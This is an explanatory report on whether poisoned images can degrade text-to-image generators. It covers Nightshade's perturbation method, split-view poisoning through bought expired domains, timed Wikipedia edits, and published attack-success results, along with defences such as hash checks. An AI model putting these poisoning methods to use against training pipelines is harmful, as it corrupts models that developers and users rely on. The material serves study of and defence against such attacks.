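# Poisoned images in training sets: can a small fraction degrade a foundation image generator?

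## How image generators are trained and what it means to poison one

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers gather a very large set of captioned images, mostly from the web, and adjust the model until it connects words such as "dog" or "cubist painting" with what they look like. Generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E learned from hundreds of millions of these image-caption pairs or more. Anyone who posts pictures online can therefore slightly influence what the next model learns. Data poisoning means deliberately putting misleading examples where a developer will collect them, so that the finished model learns something false.

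Much of the interest in poisoning image generators comes from artists who object to developers training on their work. Artists can use Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, to alter a picture slightly before posting it. A *base model* (also called a foundation model) is a large, general image generator from which many others are derived. Whether altered pictures can harm a base model is a separate and harder question than whether they can spoil a small model adapted from it.

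### From captioned pictures to a generator

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that most generators still broadly follow. Suppose one training pair is a photo of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog running on a beach". An *image encoder*, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses the photo into a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a photo of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A matching decoder can turn the latent back into pixels. A *text encoder* turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word.

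The training program then spoils the latent on purpose. It picks a noise level t at random, mixes random noise ε into the latent z to get zₜ, and has a third network, the denoiser, estimate the noise from the spoiled latent, the noise level and the caption y. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the squared error of that estimate:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, τ(y))‖²

ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate and τ is the text encoder. After each batch of pairs, the program adjusts the denoiser's weights slightly to lower L. After training, a user's prompt replaces the caption. The denoiser starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean latent remains, which the decoder turns into an image.

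The caption matters most when the noise is heavy. A heavily noised latent retains little information about the original image, so the denoiser can lower its error only by learning which latents tend to go with caption words such as "dog". The loss does not measure whether the caption is true. If enough training pairs label cats as "dog", the model with the lowest error will draw cats when prompted for a dog.

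Words influence the picture through *cross-attention*, which computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. Q comes from the positions in the latent, K and V come from the words of the caption, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Each position gets a weight for every word and takes in a weighted blend of the words. The review *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes this as a soft alignment that determines which parts of the prompt influence which regions of the image. Researchers can plot the weights for a single word as a map over the picture. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* for three further-trained copies of Stable Diffusion, using the prompt "a photo of bird" and the same random seed. In the clean copy, and in a copy with poison for the word "fish", the map for "bird" traced the outline of a bird. In a copy whose poison tied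 "bird" to chandeliers, the map traced a chandelier, which shows that the model could still draw well but had linked the word to the wrong object.

Some models from 2026 change parts of this design. The denoiser in *SeFi-Image* (2026) predicts a velocity, the difference between the clean latent and the noise, instead of the noise itself. Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* (2026) uses joint attention layers to mix word and image vectors, with no separate cross-attention step. Both models still use captions to learn what a word looks like, so false image-caption pairs could still mislead them.

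Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder along with the denoiser, but Ding and colleagues describe fixed encoders as normal practice, and the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes freezing both its text and image encoders. When both are frozen, poisoned pairs change only the denoiser. The image encoder stays the same throughout training, and it is often public. MOSS-Image uses the encoder of FLUX.2, a generator with downloadable weights, and SeFi-Image uses a modified version of the same encoder. An attacker can download the FLUX.2 encoder and work out in advance what numbers it will produce for a given picture.

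### Scratch, continued training and fine-tuning

*Training from scratch* starts from random weights, so everything the model learns about dogs comes from its training set. For a current base model, that set is huge. The SeFi-Image developers used 450 million captioned images plus 28 million synthetic pictures of text. *Lens* (2026) reports about 800 million images, and MOSS-Image reports about 3 billion, left after its developers removed duplicates and AI-generated pictures from an initial 5 billion.

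*Continued training* updates a working base model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Developers do this mainly because training from scratch is expensive. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of the first Stable Diffusion at about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000, and notes that versions 1.5 and 2.1 were built on earlier ones. SeFi-Image's developers used 9 million pairs for this stage, then refined the model on about 650,000 selected images. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also lists pretraining, continual pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as separate steps.

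A *fine-tuned derivative* is a copy of a base model trained further on a far smaller set of images, often 5 to 20, so that it learns one subject or one artist's style.

"Fine-tuning" has more than one meaning in this literature. Developers use it for the final stage of their own training, on hundreds of thousands of images, while Ding and colleagues use it for updating Stable Diffusion on 20,000 or 50,000 pairs, which is continued training in the sense above. The number of images is a better guide to the kind of training than the label. The experiments also use far fewer images than industrial training does. Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 1 million pairs, which took eight days on one GPU, and ran continued training on 100,000 (their appendix gives 50,000). Their from-scratch set is 450 times smaller than SeFi-Image's main corpus and 3,000 times smaller than MOSS-Image's.

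### A dog that the model reads as a cat

Suppose an attacker wants prompts for a dog to produce cats. The crude method, *dirty-label poison*, pairs an ordinary photo of a cat with the caption "a dog in the park". This needs no technical skill, but a person who looks at the pair will spot the mismatch, and an automatic filter may too.

*Clean-label poison* hides the mismatch inside the image. The attacker starts with a real photo of a dog and a truthful caption, then searches for a small change to the pixels, the *perturbation* δ, that moves the encoder's output towards that of a cat photo:

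minimise the distance between F(dog + δ) and F(cat), while the visibility of δ stays under a limit p

A person still sees a dog in the altered image, but the image encoder, F, maps it to a latent that resembles a cat's. The denoiser receives only latents, never pixels, so the clean-label and dirty-label pairs both train it to associate "dog" with cat-like latents, with nearly the same effect. How similar their effects are depends on how far the attacker can push the latent before the change to the image becomes too visible, and on whether the developer uses an encoder like the attacker's.

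### What can go wrong, and how researchers measure it

The claim that artists can poison AI may refer to any of three outcomes. In the first, a single concept fails. A *concept* is a word for an object or style that can be used in a prompt, and a model with a poisoned "dog" might draw cats for dogs but still draw castles and bicycles correctly. In the second, the whole base model gets worse, even on prompts that nobody attacked. The extreme case is *implosion*, where the pictures turn to incoherent noise. In the third, a fine-tuned derivative fails. For example, someone trains a copy of Stable Diffusion on a dozen of an artist's pictures and gets a poor imitation, while the base model is unaffected. Success against derivatives is weak evidence about base models, because Glaze and similar tools assume that most or all of the small training set has been altered, and no one can alter that large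 a share of 450 million images.

Each of the usual measures detects some of these events but barely detects others. *Attack success rate* is the share of images generated for a poisoned concept that fail to show it. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images per concept from prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, to classify them among 91 objects or 30 styles. They also had 185 people rate how accurately the prompt described each image, on a five-point scale, and counted the two lowest ratings as successful attacks. Even clean models scored up to 8 per cent, because the classifier and the generator both make mistakes. The measure can also understate damage. One image counted as a failed attack because CLIP classified it as a dog, although the dog had six legs. The rate for one concept, such as "dog", also doesn't measure damage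 to others, such as "castle".

For the whole model, researchers turn to two averages. *FID*, the Fréchet Inception Distance, runs a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones through an image classifier and compares the two clouds of features by their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. In tests by Shan and colleagues, a clean Stable Diffusion XL scored 15.0 and a generator of random noise scored 49.4. FID does not measure whether images match their prompts, so a model that produced a flawless image of a cat for every dog prompt might have almost the same score.

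Unlike FID, the *CLIP score* uses the prompt. It measures how closely CLIP's vector for the image aligns with its vector for the text, and higher is better. The useful range is narrow, since the clean model scores 0.33 and noise scores 0.20. Like FID, the score is an average over many prompts, here 20,000, so it can hide a failure on one concept. If 1 per cent of the prompts mentioned dogs and all of those images scored no better than noise, the average would fall only from 0.33 to about 0.329. A model can therefore do well on both metrics even if one concept has failed completely, and an attack can succeed 95 per cent of the time on one concept while almost every user would still find the base model normal.

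### Count, fraction and share

Reports of poisoning experiments measure the amount of poison in different units, and the same attack can look trivial in one unit and overwhelming in another. The *poison count* is the number of poisoned pairs in a training stage. The *poison fraction* is that number divided by the total number of pairs in the stage. The *concept share* is the number of poisoned pairs for a concept divided by the total number of pairs about that concept in the stage, including the poisoned ones.

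In each invented case below, an attacker gets 100 poisoned pictures into a training set. Only the target and the size of the set differ between cases.

| Target and size of set | Clean pairs about the concept | Poison count | Poison fraction | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harpsichord", 1 million pairs | 400 | 100 | 0.01% | 20% |
| "Dog", 1 million pairs | 9,900 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| "Harpsichord", 500 million pairs | 199,900 | 100 | 0.00002% | 0.05% |

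In the first row, poisoned images make up one picture in ten thousand of the whole set, but one in five of the harpsichord pictures. The bottom row shows that a number of poisoned images large enough to dominate a rare concept in a small experiment becomes a tiny share when the set grows and the harpsichords grow with it. Continued training complicates the comparison further, because a share of 20 per cent in the new batch leaves out every harpsichord the model learned from in earlier stages.

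Some papers use another measure, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Twenty poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones make a ratio of 20 per cent but a fraction of 16.7 per cent of the whole set. The ratio exceeds 100 per cent when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones.

### Why large generators looked safe

Most early research on poisoning dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, and suggested that attacks would be difficult. According to Shan and colleagues' summary of this work, an attacker had to poison more than 5 per cent of the training data to create a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that causes a wrong answer, and 20 per cent for an *indiscriminate* attack, which tries to lower overall accuracy. The survey *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that adding more false labels does more harm but requires control over a large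 part of the data.

More sophisticated poison did not do much more damage. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Lu, Kamath and Yu cite their own earlier attack, which added 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. It lowered a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) by 1.11 percentage points and a larger network's accuracy on small photos (CIFAR-10) by 5.54 points. That attacker knew the training data, the model and the training procedure. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), attacks that rely only on knowledge of the training data often fail against deep networks. An artist posting pictures online knows even less than those attackers.

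Lu and colleagues also found a reason to think that the barrier is partly mathematical. Training settles at weights where the pulls of all the examples cancel out. In logistic regression, a basic classifier, a single example can pull in the direction the attacker needs with a strength of at most about 0.28, however extreme the example. If the clean data pull the other way with a strength of 0.05, the attacker needs at least 0.05/0.28, or about 18 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, to reach the weights they want. Least-squares regression has no such limit, so any fraction above zero can be enough. The diffusion loss is also a squared error, which suggests the same may be true of image generators, but a deep network trained on real images is very different from least-squares regression.

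The old percentages looked prohibitive when applied to generators. Five to 20 per cent of a set of 600 million pairs is 30 to 120 million poisoned images, and for MOSS-Image it would be 150 to 600 million.

But the 20 per cent figure was for lowering a classifier's accuracy overall, which is closer to ruining a whole generator than to breaking one concept. The classifiers in those tests also had few categories, so the poisoned fraction of the whole set and the poisoned share of one category could not differ as much as they can in a generator's training set. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten categories each, so if all 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones went into one category, they would make up 3 in 13 of it, or 23 per cent. A generator has thousands of concepts. Shan and colleagues estimate that "dog" accounts for about 0.1 per cent of a typical training set, or 600,000 pairs in a set of 600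 million. To reach the same 23 per cent share of "dog", an attacker would need 180,000 poisoned images. That is still a large number, but it is a hundredth of the 18 million needed to add 3 for every 100 clean pairs in the whole set.

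## Getting altered images into a scraped training set

An artist has no access to the company that trains a base model, so a poisoned image has to reach the training set the same way other images do. The artist posts it online, and a *scraper*, a program that copies pictures and text from web pages in bulk, may later collect it. Security researchers use the term *threat model* for a description of what an attacker can and cannot do, and for artists that description consists mostly of limits.

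### What an artist controls

Artists control the pixels of their images, and on their own websites they also control the alt text, the short description in a page's code that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. Dataset builders often reuse this text as the caption. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, traces the captions of LAION, a public set of more than 5 billion image-caption pairs, to alt text on about 3 billion web pages. In a November 2023 interview for Keegan's *Meet Nightshade*, Shan said that changing the alt text is enough to make dirty-label poison, but that developers could remove such pairs fairly easily. Nightshade makes clean-label poison instead.

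The artist does not control which pages a scraper visits, when it visits them, which pictures the developer discards, or whether the developer keeps the alt text or replaces it with captions from a model. Poison also works only on later scrapes, as Shan confirmed to Keegan. The artist cannot alter pictures that a developer has already collected, or clean copies on other people's pages. Shan's answer to this uncertainty is to post altered pictures widely and rely on each one being potent, so that the attack works even if scrapers collect only a small portion of them. The case for Nightshade against base models therefore depends heavily on how few poisoned images an attack needs.

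Shan suggests that film studios and game developers could also poison their images and agree on which words to attack. Disney, for example, could treat its prints of "Cinderella" and coordinate with others on "mermaid". Coordination would help a great deal, because if a thousand people each poison a different word, every word has only a tiny share of poisoned images. Keegan raised a less sympathetic case from the Nightshade paper, in which an advertiser poisons "luxury cars" so that the model draws Teslas. Shan accepted that there might be collateral damage but thought that giving artists a way to fight back justified that risk.

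A website can do more than any single artist. Kudurru, a program from the start-up Spawning, detects attempts to download many images from a site and can then block the scraper or send it pictures that don't match the ones it requested. More than a thousand websites had joined by the time TRT World published *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*, shortly before Nightshade's release. The program can also send gigabyte-sized files to stall the download, according to Communications of the ACM. A mismatched picture under an unchanged caption is dirty-label poison, and the site sends it to the scraper during collection while human visitors still see the real picture.

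### A price on scraping

The Chicago team says in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) that its goal is "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed ..." until licensing pictures from their creators becomes a viable alternative.

Their reasoning starts from the weakness of opt-outs. A website can ask scrapers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, and artists can add their names to opt-out lists, but developers can ignore these requests "with zero consequences", according to a statement from the team reported by MediaNama (2024). Nobody outside a company can check whether it complies. Shan adds that an opt-out covers the original file or website but not copies elsewhere, and that most platforms strip out the metadata that might carry the request. Large companies have a reputation to protect, but the team argued in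 a passage quoted by Creative Bloq that smaller ones have no incentive to comply.

By this standard, poison can succeed without harming any model. If companies detect altered pictures and leave them out, Shan told Keegan, "we also win", because the artists didn't want those pictures used. That is true for the individual artist, but it weakens the pricing argument. A filter that costs little per image adds little to the cost of scraping, and the developer can keep using everyone else's unaltered work. According to Scientific American, Ben Zhao, who leads the project, said that slower or costlier training could in theory push companies to pay for image rights. The strength of that pressure depends on how much damage the poison would do if left in and how much work it takes to find.

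Other people do want to break models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement, active in August 2026, that hopes to make future systems less useful by feeding them enough bad material. Its members fail if a filter removes that material, because they need the whole model to get worse, which is much harder than keeping one artist's pictures out of it.

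### Buying addresses in the dataset

An attacker with a little money could once remove most of the artist's uncertainty by exploiting the way publishers released LAION and similar datasets, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed. The pictures in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and other people own the copyright, so the publishers released a list of 5 billion web addresses, each with a caption. Anyone who wanted to train on the set had to download the pictures from those addresses, often years after LAION's compilers had looked at them.

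In the meantime, the picture at an address can change. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this *split-view poisoning*, because the compiler and the downloader see different images. The easiest method is to register a domain name after its owner stops paying for it, then serve new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions, which are fixed in the published list, but can read them beforehand and pick addresses with useful ones.

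To see how much was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, using two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The last column below multiplies their percentages by the size of each dataset.

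| Dataset | Pairs | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |

A buyer could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year. Buyers did not need to wait for a dataset to age. Carlini and colleagues found that domains hosting 0.1 per cent of COYO-700M were already for sale on the day it was released, because its compilers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the early domains had lapsed.

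Those counts are large, but the share of each concept is small. If the 204,000 LAION-400M images have the same mix of captions as the full set, and Shan and colleagues' figure of 0.1 per cent for "dog" holds, the buyer gets about 200 of the 408,000 dog captions. That is 0.05 per cent, the same as the buyer's share of the whole set. To get a larger share of a concept, the buyer has to choose domains by subject, such as a defunct kennel club's, and accept fewer images per dollar.

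The attack also depends on people still downloading the listed images. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every request, and logged the traffic for a year. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on their six domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this count, LAION-400M had at least 10 downloads a month and LAION-2B-en at least 7. In all, more than 800 downloads would have included any images they chose to serve. Many people who used the largest lists took only a selection, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which draws almost entirely on LAION-2B-en. Such a selection would have excluded some of an attacker's images.

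Their second attack costs nothing. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of itself, and the program that makes them works through the articles in a predictable order. A vandal who edits a page just before its turn can get the edit into the snapshot even if a moderator reverts it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure well below that. The attack is mainly a worry for language models, but some of the image lists include many pictures from Wikipedia articles.

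### A thousand images against CLIP

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether such small amounts of poison have any effect. They replaced some of the pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M with poisoned ones, left the captions unchanged, and trained a version of CLIP, the model that matches images to text, on the result. They replaced only pictures at web addresses that a buyer could have controlled for $1,000. In one attack, they tried to make the trained model assign a particular picture to a wrong category, which they chose from ten kinds of object. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025 per cent of the set, they succeeded 60 per cent of the time. In another, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and 1,000 poisoned images worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

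The figure of one in 400,000 applies to a narrow attack, in which the attacker picks a single picture and needs the model to be wrong only about that picture. Clean training data contain plenty of similar pictures but little or nothing about that exact one, so very little directly counteracts the poisoned pairs. Making a generator draw cats for "dog" requires outweighing all the correctly labelled dog pictures in the set. In LAION-400M that would be roughly 400,000 pairs, and 1,000 poisoned ones would make up a quarter of 1 per cent of the concept. Making the generator worse at everything requires outweighing far more of the data.

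Success also means something different for an attack on a CLIP model than for an attack on a generator. A CLIP model with one planted wrong answer can work perfectly well for everybody else, and its developer might never notice. A generator fails visibly only when ordinary prompts repeatedly give bad pictures. Carlini and colleagues asked the earlier question of whether an outsider could get chosen images into a web-scale dataset, and did not train a generator. They found that in 2022 an outsider could do this for very little money.

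### What the publishers fixed

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file. Altering the file changes the code completely. The publisher lists each picture's hash next to its address, and the downloader discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, the publishers added hashes to six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three web datasets released in 2023, after the first version of their paper, still had no hashes.

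Requiring an exact match with the original images discards many harmless ones, because websites routinely resize and recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A developer who required a match would lose 62 per cent of the images still online. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes them.

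Checking hashes has almost no effect on artists' ability to get altered images into a training set, because it detects only changes made after the publisher lists an image, and artists alter their images before posting them. If LAION's compilers had listed a Nightshade image, they would have recorded the hash of the altered file, and every later download would have passed the check. A company that runs its own scraper has no earlier version to compare with.

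Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used their attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. Among domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed at least slightly by August 2022. The researchers sampled a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. The search would not have found altered pictures on an artist's own site, and it ended seven months before Glaze came out.

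### How many altered pictures are there?

People usually cite software downloads as the figures for the artists' side. Zhao told VentureBeat that Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, in January 2024. Longreads' *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) puts the total above 2 million by March 2025. Glaze, released in March 2023, had 1.6 million downloads by the end of that year and 3.75 million when Fu profiled Shan for the university's computer science department in 2024. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao puts Glaze's total at 5 million after 21 months, which would be December 2024, and later at almost 7 million.

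Most of these numbers have little to do with base models, because Glaze is by far the more popular tool and its makers designed it to spoil fine-tuned derivatives. In Shan's tests against base models, Glaze-style alterations did barely better than false captions. The relevant figure is the 2 million for Nightshade, but for several reasons it doesn't equal the number of poisoned training images.

Download counts can overstate the number of users, because people reinstall the software, move it to a new computer or fetch an update, and others try it once and forget about it. Zhao's team did not look up where the downloads came from. Using the tools also takes patience and a decent computer. *GLEAN* (2024), a project to remove Glaze from pictures, reports that Glazing a large collection of paintings from the WikiArt website would have taken four to seven months on one graphics card. Many artists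 could not run Glaze at all until Zhao's team offered a web version. Some also have an artistic reason to hold back, because Nightshade's changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, as its developers warned in the statement that MediaNama reported.

The artist then has to post the altered picture, a scraper has to find it, and the developer has to keep it. A rough calculation, using proportions that are pure guesses, shows how far the total might shrink. If one in four Nightshade downloads leads to someone posting 20 altered pictures, 10 million are posted. If one in five of those ends up in a particular training set, that set contains 2 million of them, which is only 0.07 per cent of a set like MOSS-Image's 3 billion. If the altered pictures are spread across subjects in the same way as the others, they also make up about 0.07 per cent of each concept, or some 2,000 poisoned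 dogs among 3 million. If the artists had all agreed to target "mermaid", the poisoned share of mermaid pictures could be enormous.

No one appears to have published a count of Glaze or Nightshade images in any actual training set. Altered pictures carry no label once they are online, as *GLEAN* notes, so counting them would first require a reliable detector. Researchers have since built detectors, but they did so to clean training data, not to count altered images. The true fraction in a current dataset could be several times the estimate above or a hundredth of it.

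### What developers have reported

No developer has publicly reported that Nightshade, Glaze or a similar tool damaged a production model, and the tools' makers do not claim such damage either. In the August 2025 dissertation, Shan sums up the tools' influence as millions of downloads, integration into creative platforms, and citations in policy discussions and court cases. Shan also writes that the tools are not foolproof and that their effect depends on how many people adopt them.

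This silence is some evidence that no large failure has happened. If a popular generator drew cats whenever somebody asked for dogs, users would notice quickly and the company could not hide it. The silence is much weaker evidence against small effects. A slight loss of quality on a rare subject could have many causes, and a company that traced it to poisoned images might remove them quietly, because publishing the discovery would encourage more people to download Nightshade.

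Developers have said very little about the tools. Shan reports that Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI knew about the Nightshade work before publication, but mentions no response from any of them. In the 2023 interview, Shan told Keegan that companies hardly talked about poisoning, so it was unclear whether they saw it as a real concern or already had ways around it.

Companies do respond publicly to other kinds of pressure from artists. In autumn 2026 Meta proposed terms that could have let its software scrape websites linked to business accounts, including artists' portfolios and shops. Some artists deleted their accounts, and one group called for a week-long "Meta blackout". On 5 November Meta paused the change indefinitely, according to IBTimes UK's *Artists Flee Instagram and Facebook in AI Theft Revolt* (2026). A spokesperson said the company wanted to keep talking to stakeholders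 and "get this right", and did not mention poisoned images.

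## The Nightshade experiment: corrupting one concept

An attacker needs more poisoned images when the training set has more clean images linked to the targeted word. Most words are linked to only a tiny share of the training images, a property that Shan and colleagues call *concept sparsity* and built Nightshade to exploit. Their tests on four generators, first published in 2023, are still the most detailed evidence that altered images can make a generator fail on a chosen word.

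### Few pictures for each word

To measure concept sparsity, Shan and colleagues examined the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a selection of 600 million image-caption pairs from LAION-5B that many developers used to train generators. The captions contained 22,833 valid English words, and the team treated every noun among them as a concept. A concept's *word frequency* is the percentage of pairs whose caption includes the word. More than 92 per cent of the concepts appear in under 0.04 per cent of pairs, or fewer than 240,000. "Dog" is common by comparison, at about 0.1 per cent.

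Counting only the word "dog" misses many pictures that teach a model about dogs, such as one captioned "my new puppy". The team also measured *semantic frequency*, which adds the pairs for closely related words. CLIP's text encoder turns each word into a vector, and the team counted two words as related if their vectors were less than 4.8 apart, a cut-off based on distances between synonyms. By this measure, more than 92 per cent of concepts are still each linked to less than 0.2 per cent of the set, or 1.2 million pairs.

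The table shows some of the words the team picked from those most used in prompts on Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The last column gives the semantic frequency multiplied by 600 million.

| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Related pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 10.1 million |
| Portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million |
| Dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 |
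| Fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 |
| Sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 5.9 million |
| Anime | 0.027% | 0.036% | 216,000 |
| Alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 |

The two measures can rank words differently. "Sculpture" appears in fewer captions than "dragon" but has more than nine times as many related pairs, because many other words have similar meanings. When the team attacked 15 objects of varying frequency, the rarer ones were easier to corrupt, and semantic frequency was the better measure of a concept's rarity. So an attacker who picks "sculpture" because few captions use the word will find it harder to corrupt than expected.

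### Building a stronger poison

The team began with dirty-label poison as a baseline, which works but takes many images.

*Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), the first version of the Nightshade paper, explains how an attack can succeed with fewer poisoned images. Each training pair pushes the model's weights in a particular direction and by a particular amount, which together are called its *gradient*. Clean pictures of dogs show different breeds in different places, and their captions mention beaches, owners and frisbees, so their pushes partly cancel out. A group of poisoned pairs that all push hard in one direction can outweigh a much larger group of clean ones. An outsider can't calculate these gradients without access to the training run, so Nightshade relies on two rules of thumb. The captions should be about the target word and little else,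 and the images should be as typical as possible of the wrong concept.

In the dog-to-cat example, the program works in three steps.

1. It takes real image-caption pairs about dogs, uses a text encoder to measure how close each caption is to the word "dog", and keeps the 5,000 closest. It then draws the number it needs at random, so that a defender can't simply repeat the procedure and find the same pairs.
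2. It asks an existing generator for "a photo of a cat" and gets one *anchor image* for each caption. For an art style, the request is for a painting in that style. These pictures show a cat much as the model already imagines one, with little else to distract from it.
3. It alters the real dog photo that belongs to each caption until the image encoder's output for it resembles the output for an anchor.

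The third step searches for the perturbation δ that gives the lowest value of

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here x is the dog photo, a is the anchor and F is the encoder. The first term is the squared distance between the encoded dog and the encoded cat, so lowering it makes the dog look more like a cat to the model. The second term penalizes visible changes. It uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which estimates how different two pictures look to a person by comparing them inside an image-recognition network. The penalty is zero below the limit p, which was 0.07. Above the limit, it grows in proportion to the excess, at a rate set by α, so a perturbation can overshoot slightly if that brings the dog much closer to the cat.

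The program repeats this adjustment 500 times. Each image took an average of 94 seconds on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, so a set of 100 takes just over two and a half hours. The anchors never go online.

Most of Nightshade's extra strength seems to come from the captions and anchors, while the perturbation disguises the poisoned images. The team also tried a simpler method, adapting Glaze, which perturbs images without Nightshade's careful choice of captions and anchors. According to Shan, that method needed 800 images for a successful attack, about as many as using false captions.

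These choices also make the test easier for the attacker than a real attack would be. The researchers could pick the most suitable captions from thousands of candidates, and all the poisoned dog images in a run targeted the same wrong concept. An artist has only their own pictures, whose descriptions may be long or may not name the subject. If one artist's dog pictures push the model towards cats and another's push it towards toasters, their effects will partly cancel out, just as those of clean pictures do.

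### Results on four models

The team trained one model from scratch, a latent diffusion model of the kind Rombach and colleagues designed, on 1 million of the 3.3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions. The clean version had an FID of 17.5, compared with 16.8 for one trained on the full set, so using less data reduced quality only slightly. The team attacked 121 objects and art styles, which had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs each in the training set.

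The other three models were Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, which their developers had already trained on about 600 million image-text pairs or more. The team updated each model with the poison and a random sample of 100,000 LAION pairs (50,000 according to the paper's appendix). The difference matters because a sample half the size would contain about half as many clean images of dogs.

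The table gives attack success as judged by the CLIP classifier. Human ratings were generally higher.

| Poison | Images per concept | Trained from scratch | Updated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False captions | 500 | 77% | weak effect |
| False captions | 750 | – | 85% |
| False captions | 1,000 | 92% | over 90% |
| Nightshade | 50 | about 70–80% | about 70–80% |
| Nightshade | 100 | – | 85% (SD-XL) |
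| Nightshade | 200 | over 84% | 96% (SD-XL) |
| Nightshade | 300 | – | 97% (SD-XL) |

When the poisoned images had false captions, human raters put the attack's success rate against the model trained from scratch at 82 per cent with 500 images and 98 per cent with 1,000. Art styles were easier to corrupt than objects. The team attributes this to a style filling the whole picture, while an object occupies only part of it.

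Nightshade needed less than a fifth as many poisoned images as false captions did. After 50 poisoned images, the model drew the wrong thing 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Raters also judged whether the pictures that the classifier still accepted as correct were usable. They found only 40 per cent usable after 25 poisoned images and 20 per cent after 50.

The last two columns are oddly similar. The pretrained models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pairs, over 400 times as many as the from-scratch model, yet about the same amount of poison corrupted them. If clean pictures protect a concept, that earlier training should have made the three large models far harder to corrupt.

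### Spread to neighbouring words

Typing "puppy" instead of "dog" mostly fails to avoid the problem in a poisoned model. The team poisoned concepts in Stable Diffusion XL and then prompted it with other words, grouped by how far their CLIP vectors lay from the poisoned concept's.

| Distance from poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
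| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning the concept "dog" also corrupted the model's images of "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". The damage can spread to related concepts even when the text encoder doesn't place them close together. After "fantasy art" was poisoned with 200 images, the model also failed on "a dragon", "a castle in the Lord of the Rings" and "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist. It still correctly drew a chair, an ordinary castle and a painting in the style of Van Gogh.

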